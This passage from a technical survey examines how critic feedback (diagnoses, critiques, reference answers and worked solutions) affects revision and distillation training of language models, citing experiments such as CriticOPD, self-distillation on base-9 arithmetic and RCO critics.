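The result for the generic message is harder to reconcile with the view that good diagnosis is essential. The message "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it" preserved two thirds of the improvement over ordinary distillation. The critique without the answer did only 0.61 points better than this message, which is barely more than the noise. Over three runs, the full feedback beat the generic message by 1.78 points, but that feedback included the answer. The generic condition also kept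 part of the diagnosis, because the critic still selected where the student should start rewriting.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of diagnosis from that of prescribed fixes, because the critic had to supply both. It compares an explanation that includes a fix with a bare answer, and the explanation works clearly better.

The student retained mostly an ability to recover from its own errors. In one test, students continued partial solutions to olympiad problems that were not in the training data. The CriticOPD student and the ordinary student did equally well on average when the partial solution was correct, but the CriticOPD student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often when it was wrong, and about 4 points more often near the end of the solution. The CriticOPD student also wrote answers almost twice as long, and it did worse than the ordinary student with a limit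 of 8,000 tokens.

### Worked solutions as training material

A critic can also hand over a worked solution, which contains the reasoning that a bare answer lacks. Another variant of CriticOPD came close to this by having the teacher, instead of the student, write the rest of the solution after the last error. The student then trained on the teacher's text. Its accuracy was 53.06%, compared with 53.72% when the student did the rewriting with the same feedback. This loss of 0.66 percentage points is only just larger than the noise.

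Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, compared answers and worked solutions more directly. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing it. One task was arithmetic in base 9, where 12 − 4 = 7. The problems never mentioned the base, so the student had to learn it from training.

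When the teacher saw full worked solutions, the student learned to calculate in base 9, as long as the teacher's parameters also moved towards the student's during training. At the three fastest rates of movement, 89% to 100% of the student's identifiable calculations were in base 9, compared with only 7% when the teacher was fixed. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the share was at most 3%, however fast the teacher moved. The student also gained less on chemistry questions when the teacher saw only the answer than when it saw the full solution.

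Training a model to imitate worked solutions can also be very effective, but it can weaken the model's existing abilities. When Zuin and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reproduce the base-9 solutions word for word, its accuracy on the task rose by 59 points, compared with 51 for the best self-distillation run. But its score on general benchmarks fell by 7.9 points, compared with only 2.8 for self-distillation.

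The solution can come from the model being trained instead of a stronger one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After each attempt, the same model rescored the attempt's tokens with feedback in its context. The feedback could be the error output from running the program, a correct solution the model had written in another attempt, or both.

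| Feedback | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Own correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

In the second and third rows, adding error output to the correct solution barely changed how often the teacher solved the problem, but it raised the trained student's accuracy by 5.7 points. A reward for immediate success would have been nearly equal for the two kinds of feedback, despite this difference in training value.

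The reason the combination works so well is less clear. In the paper's standard prompt, the error output appears only if no attempt at the problem has succeeded. So the benefit may come from learning something about problems the model can't yet solve, rather than from reading a solution and an error message side by side. Adding the failed attempt probably hurt because it biased the teacher towards writing the same program again. In 30% of cases, the teacher's new program produced the same output as the failed one.

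Maniparambil and colleagues compared giving a self-distillation teacher a critique with giving it a reference solution. They measured how much the teacher's predictions changed just after a known error, relative to the normal variation at places where the attempted solution was still correct. When Qwen3-1.7B was given the reference solution, its predictions changed about as much after errors as elsewhere, with scores between −0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations. When it was given a critique from GPT-5.2, the scores were between 0.75 and 0.99.

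They then split the critiques into two parts, the quotation of the faulty sentence and the reason it was wrong. The quotation did more to make the teacher react in the right place, while the reason did more to lower the probability of the mistaken text. On logic puzzles, this second effect was −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with the reason alone and −0.16 with the quotation alone. The reason is therefore the more important part for a developer to keep.

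The difference between critiques and reference solutions nearly disappeared when Maniparambil and colleagues used them in training. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, then tested it on puzzles with more islanders. With ordinary group-relative training, the model scored 50.9%. Adding critiques raised this by 5.5 points, adding reference solutions by 5.8, and adding both by 9.7. Evidently, a reference solution can improve training even though it doesn't mark the errors.

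The reference solutions here were complete derivations, which may be why they helped as much as critiques did. The experiment was small, with 100 training steps. Because the critics had all read the reference solution, the experiment compares two ways of passing on the same information and doesn't show that a critic without the reference would be as useful.

Critiques may be especially useful on problems the model never solves, where group-relative training has nothing to reinforce. In a pilot, Maniparambil and colleagues chose four puzzles that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Ordinary training solved one of them by chance. Training with critiques solved two of the other three, but each method was run only once.

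### The case for detailed fixes

People who build critics have good reasons to want detailed fixes. Tang and colleagues first trained critics by imitation, and these barely improved revisions. The critics' feedback usually located the error but often gave vague suggestions or just restated what the problem asked for.

Human readers also seem to like concrete advice. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with a method called RCO on five kinds of task, from dialogue to programming. They rewarded each critique by the share of its revisions that a judge model preferred to the original response. This is a measure of solver success that also works without an answer key. For comparison, they trained other critics on a judge's direct preferences between critiques.

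People then compared critiques of 200 responses, and the revisions that a small model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, made from those critiques. They preferred the RCO critique in 38.0% of cases and the comparison method's critique in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%. On programming tasks, they preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques in 67.5% of cases and those based on the other critic's in 15.0%.

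The raters also gave their main reason for each preference, and one option was that the critique offered constructive suggestions or detailed steps for revision. Yu and colleagues conclude that RCO's critiques stood out because they were accurate and clear and gave steps the reviser could easily follow. The other critics analysed errors more thoroughly, but their suggestions were vaguer, and they sometimes misidentified what they were criticising.

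These ratings are good evidence against vague feedback, but they don't show that a critic should hand over the solution. In the counting problem, "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice" is specific, unlike "Check how you combined the two groups", but it still leaves the repair to the reviser. The raters' option also covered both suggestions and full revision steps, so the ratings can't show which they valued.

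Preferred critiques did not always lead to better revisions, either. On question answering, raters preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 42.5% to 22.5%, but slightly preferred the revisions made with the untrained critic's critiques, by 42.5% to 37.5%. With 40 responses per task, that second gap is only two responses, too small to show a clear difference.

### Dependence and wrong fixes

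A revision can look much better than the reviser could produce alone. CriticOPD tested this by having a student that had not yet trained on critiques rewrite its wrong solutions with the critique in view. It then removed the critique three quarters of the way through the rewritten part and had the student finish alone. The student reached the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 3% from the same point in its original solutions. The teacher, which still had the critique, succeeded 67% of the time from the rewritten text. The teacher is also the stronger model, but the student's low success rate suggests that even a mostly rewritten solution was rarely enough for it to succeed without help.

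This matters a great deal when a developer trains a model on its revised solutions and then deploys it alone, and less if a critic will always be available. The same paper tested Critique-GRPO, which gave students critiques and the answer and rewarded them for correct solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 34.1% before any training and 31.9% afterward. Critique-GRPO differs from CriticOPD in too many ways to conclude that giving the answer caused the drop, but the student clearly did not retain what the feedback had helped it to do.

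Fixes can also be wrong. When the CriticOPD teacher had to find errors without the reference answer, only 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, according to a judge model. If each listed error has a 77% chance of being real, and the mistakes are independent, then all the errors in a list of three are real less than half the time. A reviser that follows every instruction will often change a correct step. An explanation at least gives the reviser a claim to check against its own work before changing anything.

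A critique can even end with the right answer when its reasoning is wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-1.7B, given the reference solution, criticises its own attempt at one of the islander puzzles. An islander called Liam denies a claim that is always false, so he is telling the truth, but the attempt concluded that he was lying. The critique lists five "errors", describes all five as correct, and repeats the false argument about Liam. Yet it ends with the reference answer, in which Liam tells the truth.

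A reviser that copied the last line would succeed. If a developer then trained the reviser on that revision, the training example could pair the right answer with the argument that led to the wrong one.

### When handing over the solution is the better choice

Giving the solution is most clearly justified for a one-off repair. A reviser whose parameters don't change keeps nothing after the conversation, whether the feedback explained the error or supplied the fix. Only the chance of a correct result matters then, and in the software experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, a strong critic raised that chance far more by dictating commands and code than by giving high-level advice.

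Handover is also much safer if someone can check the fix. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a critic gives the right answer 70% of the time, both on the problems the solver got right and on those it got wrong. If the reviser copies every answer the critic gives, 70 end up correct. If a reliable check rejects wrong revisions and keeps the original attempts, 88 end up correct: the original 60 plus 28 of the 40 failures. Real critics do worse on the problems that solvers fail, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a wrong fix would still only waste time. Program tests provide such a check only for the cases they cover, and they can miss other faults, such as a correct replacement program being too slow for larger inputs.

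When a check is available, the critic can diagnose the error first and supply the fix only if the revision fails. In the earlier example, diagnosis repaired 30% of wrong attempts and handing over the solution repaired 38%. If the two succeed independently, trying both repairs about 57%, in either order. Starting with the diagnosis doesn't lower final accuracy, and it produces more revisions that the reviser worked out itself, which a developer can later use for training.

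Finally, some revisers can't make use of a diagnosis. If the chance of repairing an attempt from a correct diagnosis fell from 60% to 20% in that example, diagnosis would repair only 10% of wrong attempts. Capable models have similar trouble with problems beyond their reach. Maniparambil and colleagues had Olmo-3-32B-Think resume its wrong solutions to 19 hard mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in eight attempts. Only 9.3% of its new attempts succeeded with a critique informed by the reference solution, compared with 4.3% with just a cue to reconsider. Such a reviser is likely to benefit more from a correct worked solution than from another explanation of the error. If the developer also wants to train the model, the solution should include the reasoning as well as the answer.
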